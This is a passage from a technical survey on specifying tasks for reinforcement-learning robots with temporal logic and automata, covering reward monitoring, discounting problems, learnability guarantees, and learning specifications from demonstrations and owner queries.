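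Another approach is to reward partial success. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) give each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They combine these degrees much as STL combines scores, except that "not" subtracts the degree from 1. For φ U ψ, they take the smaller of two values at each step: the degree of ψ at that step and the lowest degree of φ at any earlier step. The formula's score is the highest of the results.

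Suppose *plate* and *bowl* measure how close each dish is to its place on the table.

| Step | *plate* | *bowl* | Score of ¬bowl U plate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

At step 2, the robot moved the bowl towards the table too early, so ¬bowl fell to 0.6 and the final score can't exceed that. The monitor stores the lowest and highest degrees so far and gives the current score as the reward at every step. A yes-or-no monitor would give no reward for the first two steps.

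Unlike potential-based shaping, graded rewards can change which policy is best. A robot that holds the plate just above the table earns 0.9 per step. If the task ended as soon as the plate touched the table, holding it just above the table forever would be worth 9 and putting it down at once would be worth 1. In Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments, graded rewards led to more complete tasks than yes-or-no rewards in 11 of 12 environments, though handwritten rewards usually did better still.

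### Formulas over endless histories

The usual rule for endless histories, Büchi acceptance, requires the automaton to visit an accepting state infinitely often. For G F stove ("keep checking the stove"), two memory states are enough. The automaton enters the accepting state whenever the robot checks the stove, and the other state on all other steps.

The formula F G docked requires the robot to stay in its charging dock forever from some point on. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this, because whenever the robot docks, the automaton's next state would have to depend on whether the robot will leave again.

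With a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, the agent decides when to guess that the robot has docked for good. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes such an automaton for formulas of this kind. The automaton starts in a memory state that allows the robot to enter and leave the dock. At any moment, the agent can make the guess by having the automaton jump to an accepting state. If the robot then leaves the dock, the automaton fails permanently. If the agent never jumps, the automaton never accepts. The jump is an extra action in the product MDP, so the agent can learn when to take it as it learns any other action.

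Earlier work used deterministic Rabin automata instead. These have one or more pairs of "good" and "bad" transitions, and they accept a history if, for at least one pair, the good transitions keep happening forever and the bad ones eventually stop. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing one pair and rewarding its good transitions while penalizing its bad ones. They claimed that if some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, then with a suitable pair and settings, any policy that maximizes the reward is also certain to satisfy it.

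*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample with four rooms in a square. The robot starts in one corner, must eventually stay for good in either of the two neighbouring rooms, and must never enter the room diagonally opposite. At each step it can rest or move, and if it moves, chance decides which of the two adjacent rooms it enters. Moving once and then resting always satisfies the formula. But the reward is based on one pair, and each pair covers only one of the two acceptable rooms. If the robot lands in the other one, the reward encourages it to move again, and it may enter the forbidden room. If both directions are equally likely, the policy that maximizes the reward satisfies the formula only two-thirds of the time, whichever pair the designer picks.

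A limit-deterministic automaton avoids this problem if it lets the agent jump after seeing which room it has reached. If the agent had to choose a room before moving, the automaton would work no better than picking a pair in advance. Researchers call an automaton "good for MDPs" if combining it with an environment never lowers the best achievable satisfaction probability. *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Hahn et al.) later reported that such Büchi automata had fixed the failed translations.

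### How discounting can reverse a preference

Even with the right automaton, discounting can make the agent prefer a policy that breaks the specification more often. Suppose one route to the goal takes two steps and succeeds 80% of the time, and another takes ten steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the short route has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 and the long one has 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so the agent learns to take the short route even though it fails 20% of the time.

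In this example, the safe route has the higher expected discounted reward for any γ above about 0.973. But if the safe route were 1,000 steps longer than the short one, γ would have to be above 0.9997, and a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell how high γ must be. If the task ends, the designer can stop discounting, so that the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the specification. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a deterministic environment.

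On endless histories, a higher γ can increase the reward advantage of an option that is less likely to satisfy the formula. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, option A is certain to visit an accepting state every second step forever. With probability α, option B visits one at every step forever, and otherwise it fails for good. A is the better choice because the formula only requires that the visits never stop, but the reward also depends on how often they occur. With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). For α = 0.8, that is 5.3 against 8 when γ = 0.9, and 50 against 80 when γ = 0.99. Averaging the reward per step instead of discounting it still favours B, with 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses a version in which B fails only 1% of the time.

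Voloshin and colleagues solve this with eventual discounting, which applies γ only when the automaton is in an accepting state. The time between visits to accepting states therefore doesn't reduce the value. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of 10 and B has a value of 8, which is the right order. In the two-route example, the long route now scores 1 and the short route 0.8.

Hahn and colleagues' earlier solution is almost equivalent. Each accepting transition has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending the run with a reward of 1, and there is no other discounting. A policy that keeps making accepting transitions forever therefore eventually receives the reward, however rarely they occur.

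If ζ and γ are equal, both methods in effect give a history with k accepting visits a score of 1 − γᵏ. A history that satisfies the formula scores 1. One that makes ten visits and then fails should score 0, but it scores about 0.1 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 with γ = 0.999. Voloshin and colleagues proved that the learned policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most

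2 · ln(1/γ) · K,

where K is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on histories that end up failing. If K is 10, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points with γ = 0.99 and 2 points with γ = 0.999. The designer usually doesn't know K, so choosing γ still involves some guesswork. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) similarly proves that suitable rewards and discounts exist for any formula and any finite environment.

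Removing the discount between visits also removes the agent's reason to hurry, since tea in ten steps scores the same as tea in ten thousand. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) instead builds discounting into the logic, so that satisfying a goal sooner scores higher, as does delaying an unavoidable failure. This may be closer to what someone waiting for tea wants. But the formula no longer has its usual meaning, and if its parts use different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory.

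### Why most LTL formulas come without a guarantee

Once a designer has chosen a reward that ranks policies correctly, the next problem is how much experience the agent needs. The standard guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

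Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee in every environment only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "The robot is docked now and at the next step" is finitary, but "the robot eventually reaches the study" isn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot has to reach the study and is standing in a lobby with a red button and a green one. In one building, each press of the red button has a small probability p of letting the robot into the study, and each press of the green one has the same probability of trapping it in a storeroom forever. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In the other building, the buttons' effects are swapped.

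If p is 0.00001, the probability that 1,000 presses reveal anything is only 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The other 99% of the time, the robot has to guess which button is right. It is certain to reach the study eventually if it keeps pressing the right button, and certain to end up in the storeroom if it keeps pressing the wrong one. Pressing both equally often gives it only a 50% chance of reaching the study.

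In general, the algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses. For 90% confidence, this is about 161,000 presses when p = 0.00001 and about 1.6 million when p is ten times smaller. So no fixed number of presses is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern that settles it one way if repeated forever, although after any number of repetitions, a different continuation would settle it the other way. For G ¬break ("never break anything"), the pattern is a step without a breakage. They label the lobby and the two rooms so that waiting in the lobby produces the pattern, one room continues it forever and the other departs from it. For G ¬break, the robot would break something only in the storeroom. Satisfying the formula then requires finding the right button, so it is just as hard to learn as reaching the study.

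The theorem also shows that every finitary formula has a guarantee. If the first 100 steps determine whether a formula is satisfied, an event with a probability of 0.00001 per step can change the satisfaction probability by at most about 0.001, so an agent that never sees the event loses almost nothing. The proof adds the automaton's memory to the state, which turns the formula into an ordinary reward over a fixed number of steps. Algorithms with guarantees for such rewards already exist.

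None of the three wishes in the household robot example is finitary over infinite histories, because the plate may still arrive later, the robot may still walk in without knocking, and the promised tea may still come.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but an agent can still learn to satisfy these wishes in many environments. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms on the two-button problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned, but they needed more steps as p shrank.

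### Ways round the theorem

The simplest way around the theorem is to add a deadline. "The plate comes before the bowl, within 20 steps" is finitary, and owners often have some deadline in mind. LTL formulas with deadlines can get long, because stating that something holds for 100 steps takes 100 separate terms, but other specification languages have shorter notation.

A second way is to assume something about the environment. If the robot knows that p is at least 0.01, the minimum for 90% confidence falls from 161,000 presses to 161. Perez and colleagues' algorithm must be given the recurrence time, which is roughly how many steps the agent must watch before its behaviour so far shows what it will do forever. The algorithm treats every action the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it led straight to success, which makes the agent try it. Given the recurrence time, the number of samples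 the algorithm needs grows only polynomially.

Perez and colleagues also give an upper limit on the recurrence time that the designer can use if they know only the smallest transition probability. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 600 billion steps. The actual recurrence time may be far shorter, but the designer would need another way to find out.

A third way is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective has a guarantee if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H after which nothing can change the score by more than ε. A discounted reward machine meets this condition because it gives almost no weight to the distant future. "Eventually reach the study" fails it, because two histories can match for any number of steps and still score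 0 and 1. The paper also proves that a computable objective is learnable with a finite amount of computation.

However, this guarantee applies to the discounted score. With γ = 0.9, an agent choosing between the two routes is guaranteed to learn a policy close to the best by that score, so it will take the short route and fail 20% of the time. For an endless formula, the designer needs to know more about the environment to get a finite-sample guarantee for a score that ranks policies correctly. Without that knowledge, they can get the guarantee only for a score that may rank policies wrongly.

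Some methods give weaker guarantees. Yang and colleagues describe one that runs for a fixed time and then reports a guaranteed bound on how far its policy is from the best one, although the bound may be 100 percentage points, which is uninformative. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* proves that an agent can learn any LTL objective in the limit, meaning that its policy approaches the best one as its experience grows without end. These results are for environments with finitely many states. For continuous environments, which include those of most real robots, Shao describes guarantees for LTL objectives as an open problem.

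An owner can also test the policy after training, which doesn't require any guarantee about how the agent learned it. If the formula has a deadline, each run either satisfies or violates it. By a standard inequality that Perez and colleagues also use, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the satisfaction probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This method also works for continuous environments and neural network policies, as long as the robot is tested under the conditions in which it will work.

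## Can a specification be learned from demonstrations?

A robot's owner who can't write a formula may still be able to do the task while the robot watches. The robot then has to use the recorded histories, called demonstrations, to infer the formula or automaton the owner was following.

Good examples can't settle this alone, because looser formulas fit them too. Suppose the owner lays the table ten times. The plate always goes down before the bowl and, as it happens, the fork always goes down before the spoon. All ten histories satisfy every formula in this list:

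- true (anything goes)
- F bowl
- F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate)
- F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) ∧ (¬spoon U fork)
- a formula that accepts exactly these ten histories and no others

A robot that learned "true" could leave the table bare, and one that learned the last formula would fail as soon as it needed an eleventh way of laying the table. Learning a reward instead of a formula has the same problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that a reward of 0 in every state makes every demonstration optimal. So every method needs some further reason to prefer one formula that fits the demonstrations over another.

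### Counting clauses

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' theorem to score candidate formulas. A formula's probability given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior (how plausible it was beforehand) times its likelihood (how probable the demonstrations are if the formula is correct). The formulas join clauses of three kinds with "and".

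| Template | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G τ | The person's hands stay clear of the centrepiece |
| Eventually | π → F ω | If there is soup, the bowl reaches the table |
| In this order | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | If the meal needs a plate, no bowl before the plate |

Here τ and ω are propositions, and π is a condition that matters only at the start of the history, such as soup being on the menu.

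Only the order wish, of the household robot's three, fits these templates exactly. The ordering template uses the strong "until", so its version of the knocking rule would be violated if the robot never went near the study. The promise formula doesn't fit either, because the robot makes its promise partway through the history.

The prior includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with a probability of 80%. For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues tried three priors. The first puts all subtasks in a single sequence. The second allows several separate sequences, with no order between them. The third arranges subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything on the branches below it. To sample from the second prior, a program shuffles the subtasks and goes down the list, starting a new sequence after each one with a probability of 30%. With only a fork and a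 spoon, this gives a 35% chance of a fork-first rule, a 35% chance of a spoon-first rule and a 30% chance of no ordering rule.

For the likelihood, they note that N clauses can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, only one of which makes the whole formula true. With no other information, they treat all the combinations as equally likely to come up by chance, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula contributes a factor of 2ᴺ to its likelihood. Each extra clause that the data satisfy therefore doubles the likelihood once per demonstration. After the owner's ten demonstrations, the likelihood favours the formula with the superfluous fork clause over the same formula without it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The prior for separate sequences doesn't correct this. With only the fork and spoon to order, it slightly favours the fork rule over no rule, which raises the odds to about 1,195 to 1.

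The doubling would be justified if people chose with equal probability between options they didn't care about, since ten forks in a row would then have a 1-in-1,024 chance of occurring. But people have habits, and they may reach for a fork each time just because the forks are at the front of the drawer.

More demonstrations help a learner rule out coincidental orderings but not habitual ones. Eight pieces form 28 pairs. Suppose the real rules fix the order of three pairs, and each of the other 25 is equally likely to come in either order. About six of those 25 would keep the same order across three demonstrations by chance. Across ten, usually none would. A habitual ordering would persist, and each demonstration would double the odds the learner gives to its being a rule.

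Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives every formula that fits the same score, regardless of its number of clauses. This likelihood did worse on a simulated task with four places to visit in a fixed order, because it favoured simple formulas that ruled out very little. The bonus for extra clauses helps avoid this problem, but it also favours formulas that include the demonstrators' habits.

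### A habit at the dinner table

In one test, six participants gave 71 demonstrations of laying a table while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true rules were to keep clear of the centrepiece, to place every piece the meal needed, and to put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

With the prior over separate sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior over trees, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations had one extra clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Participants had violated this clause only four times. Shah and colleagues had intended one violation to cancel the support of four demonstrations that fit, but the four violations weren't enough to remove the clause.

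They say that extra ordering clauses over-constrain the task but don't cause incorrect behaviour. That is reasonable when the robot has a full set of cutlery, but if all the forks are in the dishwasher, the extra clause prevents it from putting out the spoons while it waits. A runtime monitor using the same formula would also have raised a false alarm in four of the 71 demonstrations.

The other test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had met three objectives, so the method could learn from failures as well as successes. The table shows how well the method predicted the expert's verdicts on exercises it hadn't seen, measured by weighted F1, a standard score with a maximum of 1.

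| Objective | Neural networks | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and keep air superiority | 0.533 | 0.674 |
| Destroy the target in the time allowed | 0.533 | 0.712 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.481 | 0.877 |

The neural networks were a weak baseline. They learned from only 18 exercises at a time and tended to predict the most common outcome whatever happened. The advantage of the formulas is that people can read them and spot mistakes. When Shah and colleagues ran the method on all 24 exercises, the formula for the third objective correctly limited friendly losses to 25%. It also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. These two requirements are unrelated to the objective, but both were usually met when it was. Under this formula, a commander who called off the attack and brought everyone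 home would fail the objective.

Adding failed demonstrations to the data doesn't fix this kind of mistake. If a formula accepts a failed demonstration, the formula is too loose, but only a successful demonstration that violates a clause can show that the clause is unnecessary. People with strong habits rarely provide one.

### Acting on several formulas at once

A robot doesn't have to bet everything on the most probable formula. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the robot a whole list of formulas with their probabilities. Each formula contributes +1 if the robot satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't. They propose four ways to use these scores:

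- Most likely: count only the most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: add up the scores of all the formulas and ignore their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: multiply each score by the formula's probability before adding.
- Chance constrained: choose an acceptable risk δ, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and weight those as in minimum regret.

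Suppose there is a 70% chance that the owner just wants a plate and a bowl on the table and a 30% chance that the plate also has to come first. Under minimum regret, putting the bowl down first scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and putting the plate down first scores 1. The robot starts with the plate, although the ordering rule probably doesn't exist, because that order satisfies both possible specifications. A robot that follows only the most likely formula could use either order.

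The choice matters more when the formulas conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a formula with a probability of 80% requires the agent to visit a place, and two others, with probabilities of 5% and 15%, forbid the visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas and violates the probable one, while minimum regret does the opposite.

Shah and colleagues tested three of these methods on a robot arm, using the formulas inferred from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations. Of the 25 candidate formulas, the true one was only the fourth most probable, and the most probable one left out a real ordering rule. They ran each policy 20 times on the arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

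| Policy | Formulas used | Violations with the arm | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The policy with three formulas almost never broke a real rule, even though the true formula wasn't one of them. Following three imperfect formulas can keep the robot from breaking any real rule if each rule appears in at least one formula and the robot can satisfy all three together.

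The minimum-regret policy is safer but less flexible. It used fewer than a third of the 6,720 orders that the real rules allow for the eight pieces. It also requires more computation, since the automaton for all 25 formulas had 3,025 memory states, compared with 193 for the most likely formula alone, and the product MDP had 774,400 states. A robot using this policy follows the owner's habits along with the rules, so the approach protects much better against missing clauses than against superfluous ones.

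### Could it have happened by chance?

Counting clauses ignores how hard each clause is to satisfy. Staying out of the lava is strong evidence of a purpose if lava covers most of the floor, but hardly any evidence if there is only one small pool in a corner. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) therefore ask how surprising the demonstrations would be if the agent chose its actions at random.

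Let n be the number of demonstrations, p the share of them that satisfy the formula, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. The method rejects any formula for which p is less than q. Otherwise, the formula's score is

n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming nothing about the demonstrator beyond how often they succeed. With five demonstrations, the scores work out like this.

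| Case | p | q | Score | Weight relative to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" (anything goes) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy to satisfy by chance | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 32 |
| Hard to satisfy by chance | 1 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 10 billion |
| Hard, and one demonstration fails | 0.8 | 0.01 | 15.9 | about 8 million |

The last row is useful because demonstrators make mistakes. A failed attempt weakens the evidence for the formula but doesn't rule it out, and nobody has to label the failures.

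The problem with habits remains. If random actions put the fork before the spoon half the time, adding the fork clause halves q, and ten demonstrations favour it by 1,024 to 1, as before. The formula that accepts only the ten recorded histories does even better, since no other formula that fits them all is harder to satisfy by chance. It loses only if it is left out of the candidates or given a low prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia regard good priors as essential for avoiding such overfitting, but leave open how to choose them.

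### Why learned rewards combine badly

In the 2017 paper's experiment, a robot moves around a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. It already has the task "recharge and avoid lava". Five demonstrations are meant to teach it that if it gets wet, it also has to dry off before recharging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave the algorithm 930 candidate formulas, and after about 95 seconds it found the right one, which in this notation is G(water → (¬recharge W dry)).

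They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to learn from demonstrations, which looks for a reward that explains the behaviour. For the simpler task of recharging without touching lava, the learned reward worked on the original map but sent the robot through the lava when they removed one charging tile.

To see how this can happen, suppose recharging has a reward of 10 and touching lava has a reward of −3, both invented numbers, and the discount factor is γ = 0.69, as in their example.

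| Route | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Three steps to charger A, no lava | 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 3.3 |
| Two steps to charger B, through lava on the first | 10 × 0.69² − 3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.7 |
| Eight steps to charger B, around the lava | 10 × 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.5 |

With both chargers available, the robot goes to A and seems to have learned to avoid lava. Without A, it walks through the lava to B. The demonstrations were consistent with a strict rule against entering lava, but the reward only imposed a penalty for it, which reaching B outweighed.

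Combining two learned rewards raises the same difficulty. If the designer adds a reward for drying off to the reward for recharging, the result depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor. With formulas, the designer can join the two with "and" and has no relative weights to get wrong. The joint formula means the same thing on every map, but it gives no guidance on a map where no route satisfies both parts.

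### Demonstrators who slip

The 2017 method works properly only if actions have predictable results or the demonstrator fixes a plan in advance. Otherwise, its model of the demonstrator is too optimistic, because it lets choices depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia correct this with causal entropy, which lets each choice depend only on past events. The demonstrator in their model prefers actions that make success more likely, but doesn't always take the best one.

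In one test, wind blew the demonstrator off course, so the only demonstration failed. The older method assigned the true formula a lower likelihood than a formula that allows any behavior. The newer method gave the true formula more than three times the relative likelihood of the alternatives, because the attempted moves were still towards the goal.

A larger test used six unlabelled demonstrations of the task with lava and water. In one, the agent kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The table gives the natural logarithm of each formula's likelihood relative to "true".

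| Rules in the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| None ("true") | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true formula ranks first, ahead of the next by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. An algorithm can't judge rules one at a time, because a rule's effect on the score depends on which other rules are included. Adding the lava rule to "recharge" alone lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to the other two rules together raises the score from 15 to 27. However, this test only ranks eight formulas that the researchers had already written, and doesn't address the separate problem of finding the right formula among millions.

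*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) tackles that problem without templates, by searching over automata. Suppose the wind pushes an agent into the water, and the agent then detours to a drying tile instead of taking a shorter path to the charger. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising. The algorithm tentatively labels the shorter path unacceptable, looks for a small automaton that rejects it, checks what is still surprising and repeats. It prefers automata that are small and make the demonstrations unsurprising.

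Given the two known rules and one incomplete demonstration, the algorithm found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Without the rules, it used two complete demonstrations. Both times it learned that the agent must dry off before recharging. To help the search, the researchers merged repeated colours into one, which biases it towards automata that don't count and would hide a rule about watering the plants every second day.

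The best automata still differed from the true one in ways that hardly affected behaviour on that map. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If a task includes avoiding lava but the demonstrator's map has none, nobody can learn that part of the task by watching.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, work out the exact extent of this limitation for reward machines. Their observer sees the environment's states, the labels and the agent's actions, but not its rewards or memory states. The observer can collect at most a prefix tree policy, a table that gives the probability of each action for every environment state and every sequence of labels that could have led to it.

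For example, suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and then the study, and the state records only which room it is in. In the hall, it turns towards the kitchen if the labels so far are "hall", and towards the study if they are "hall, kitchen, hall". The environment state is the same, so the two label sequences must have led to different memory states. The algorithm collects all such pairs of sequences up to some length, then looks for the smallest machine that puts the two sequences in each pair into different memory states. It starts with one memory state and adds more until it succeeds. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning then infers the rewards.

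Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they produce the same prefix tree policy there. Demonstrations from that environment, however many, cannot distinguish them. Potential-based shaping produces such pairs because it changes the rewards but not the best policy.

Shehab and colleagues found a case where even the number of memory states was unclear from the behaviour. A robot had to stack blocks in two arrangements in sequence, without passing through a bad arrangement. After either success or failure, nothing it did could change its future rewards, so it acted at random. The true machine had four memory states, but one with three explained the behaviour equally well. The smaller machine may be adequate for predicting what the robot does but useless for monitoring it, because it doesn't distinguish success from failure.

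Their main theorem guarantees a policy-equivalent machine if the observer knows the prefix tree policy for all label sequences up to length

|S| · u²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of memory states. For a robot patrolling four rooms in order, on a grid of 16 squares, this is 16 × 4² = 256. In practice, length 6 was enough. The algorithm found six machines, all of them the true one with its memory states renamed. With a hallway between the rooms, it needed length 9, because the robot took longer to reach each memory state.

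The theorem requires exact action probabilities, which real observers don't have. With a finite set of demonstrations, the algorithm estimates the probabilities and separates two label sequences only when the estimates give high confidence that they differ. Some separations will still be wrong, so it looks for a machine that satisfies as many as possible. On a simulated arm that had to touch three targets in order, 1.4% to 1.9% of the separations were wrong, and no machine could satisfy them all. Even with a million demonstrations, two different machines fitted equally well.

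### Thirsty mice and optimal owners

Shehab and colleagues also used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. The data consisted of 200 paths of 22 steps each, with labels for the water port, the home location and everywhere else. When allowed at most two memory states, the algorithm found a single machine, which matched other researchers' observation that the mice first head for the water and then explore or go home.

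This doesn't show that the mice have a preference about order. A drink makes a mouse less thirsty, and thirst wasn't part of the recorded state. The second memory state may stand in for thirst, as one extra bit did for the knock at the study door. The limit of two memory states also ruled out any more complicated explanation.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that they maximize their total reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The algorithm needs this assumption only to fill in the rewards, since it can find the memory states of any demonstrator who uses a finite machine. But the rewards are the part that describes what people want. If an owner always reaches for the fork first out of habit, an algorithm that assumes optimality has to assign rewards that make the habit worthwhile. The learned machine is guaranteed to predict the owner's behaviour,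 but it may not show what the owner would accept from a robot.

### What people still have to supply

All these methods start with propositions and labels that people have chosen. They differ in how much else they need.

| Method | Specifications it considers | Demonstrations in its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | Clauses from three templates | Up to 71 for the dinner table |
| Comparison with random actions | 930 formulas from a small grammar | 5 |
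| Causal entropy | 8 formulas | 6 in the larger test |
| Automaton search | Automata over four colours, with small ones preferred | 1 or 2 |
| Prefix tree policies | Reward machines up to a chosen size | 200 for the mice, 1 million for the simulated arm |

The small numbers of demonstrations are less impressive than they look, because the list of candidate formulas already supplies much of the information. Five demonstrations can pick one formula out of 930 partly because somebody made sure that the right formula was on the list.

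The choice of propositions matters even more than the templates or the size limit. If there is no proposition for knocking, a history with a knock has the same labels as one without, and no number of demonstrations will teach the robot to knock. Leaving out propositions about cutlery could stop the robot from learning the fork habit, but it would also stop the robot from learning any real rule about cutlery. Labels from a vision-language model, as in *RM-VLM*, could save much of the labour, but somebody still has to decide what the model should look for.

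The owner can also help by varying the demonstrations. If the owner moves the forks to the back of the drawer and then starts putting the spoons down first, that is evidence against the fork rule. The robot could also ask whether the order matters, and one answer might correct a mistake that remained after 71 demonstrations.

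## Can people supply a specification by comparing behaviours or in plain language?

A robot that has watched its owner lay the table ten times can't tell whether a pattern it saw is a rule or just a habit, but it can ask the owner. The owner can answer without writing a formula, by judging one history, comparing two histories, or describing the rule in their own words.

### Asking about one history at a time

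The best history to ask about is one where the robot can't predict the owner's verdict. The robot that gives a 70% chance to "a plate and a bowl on the table" and a 30% chance to the same rule with the plate first will start with the plate when it has to act, because that order satisfies both formulas. Asking about that order would teach it nothing, since the owner will accept it whichever formula is right. It would learn much more by asking about a history that starts with the bowl. If the owner accepts that history, the ordering rule is almost certainly wrong, and if the owner objects, the rule is almost certainly right.

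*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) added such questions to the Bayesian method that had learned the fork habit. After two demonstrations, the robot finds the outcome whose probability of acceptance is closest to 50%, acts out a history that leads to it, and waits for the person to accept or reject it. If the person accepts a history that violates an unnecessary clause, that clause is nearly ruled out. Demonstrations from people with strong habits rarely rule out such clauses.

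In simulations where a program played the teacher, the robot that asked questions ended up closer to the true formula than one that saw only demonstrations, given the same number of histories. The demonstration-only robot was about as confident in its conclusions, so it was more often both confident and wrong.

The researchers then had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 over a video link. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three attempts by the robot. The robot then made no mistakes in its test runs, although its most probable formula was often wrong. That formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught a task with five required pieces, but for only two of the six who taught a task with two optional pieces and a forbidden one. The robot could still succeed because it was trying to satisfy several formulas at once, a protection that a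 monitor using only the most probable formula would not have.

People gave these answers, but the researchers supplied the table settings, so the study shows that people can convey rules they have been given. The method assumes that the teacher's judgements are perfect, but someone teaching their own preference might be unsure of the answer, or answer the same question differently the next day.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, learn specifications without demonstrations or fixed templates. Their program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the user's answers so far. It picks two of these formulas, finds a history that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user whether that history is acceptable. Either answer rules out one of the two. If no such history exists, the formulas are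 equivalent, and the program drops one of them without asking.

Suppose the hypothesis is ¬enter W knock, which requires a knock only before the first entry, and the rival requires a new knock before every entry. Only the hypothesis allows the robot to knock, enter, leave and enter again without knocking again. An owner who objects to that history rules out the hypothesis.

The program found a formula equivalent to the right one in all 180 runs, which covered 36 target formulas. It needed 16.2 answers on average when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 12.5 when it could ask only about histories possible in a simulated environment. Most of these answers were about an initial batch of ten random histories. The largest targets took 20.9 answers on average, with up to 5.1 million candidates on the list. So few answers were needed because each one can eliminate a large share of the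 list. If every answer halved it, 23 answers would reduce 5.1 million formulas to one.

All the answers came from a program that had the target formula and made no mistakes. The learner also had the target's size to within one symbol. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong answers to future work.

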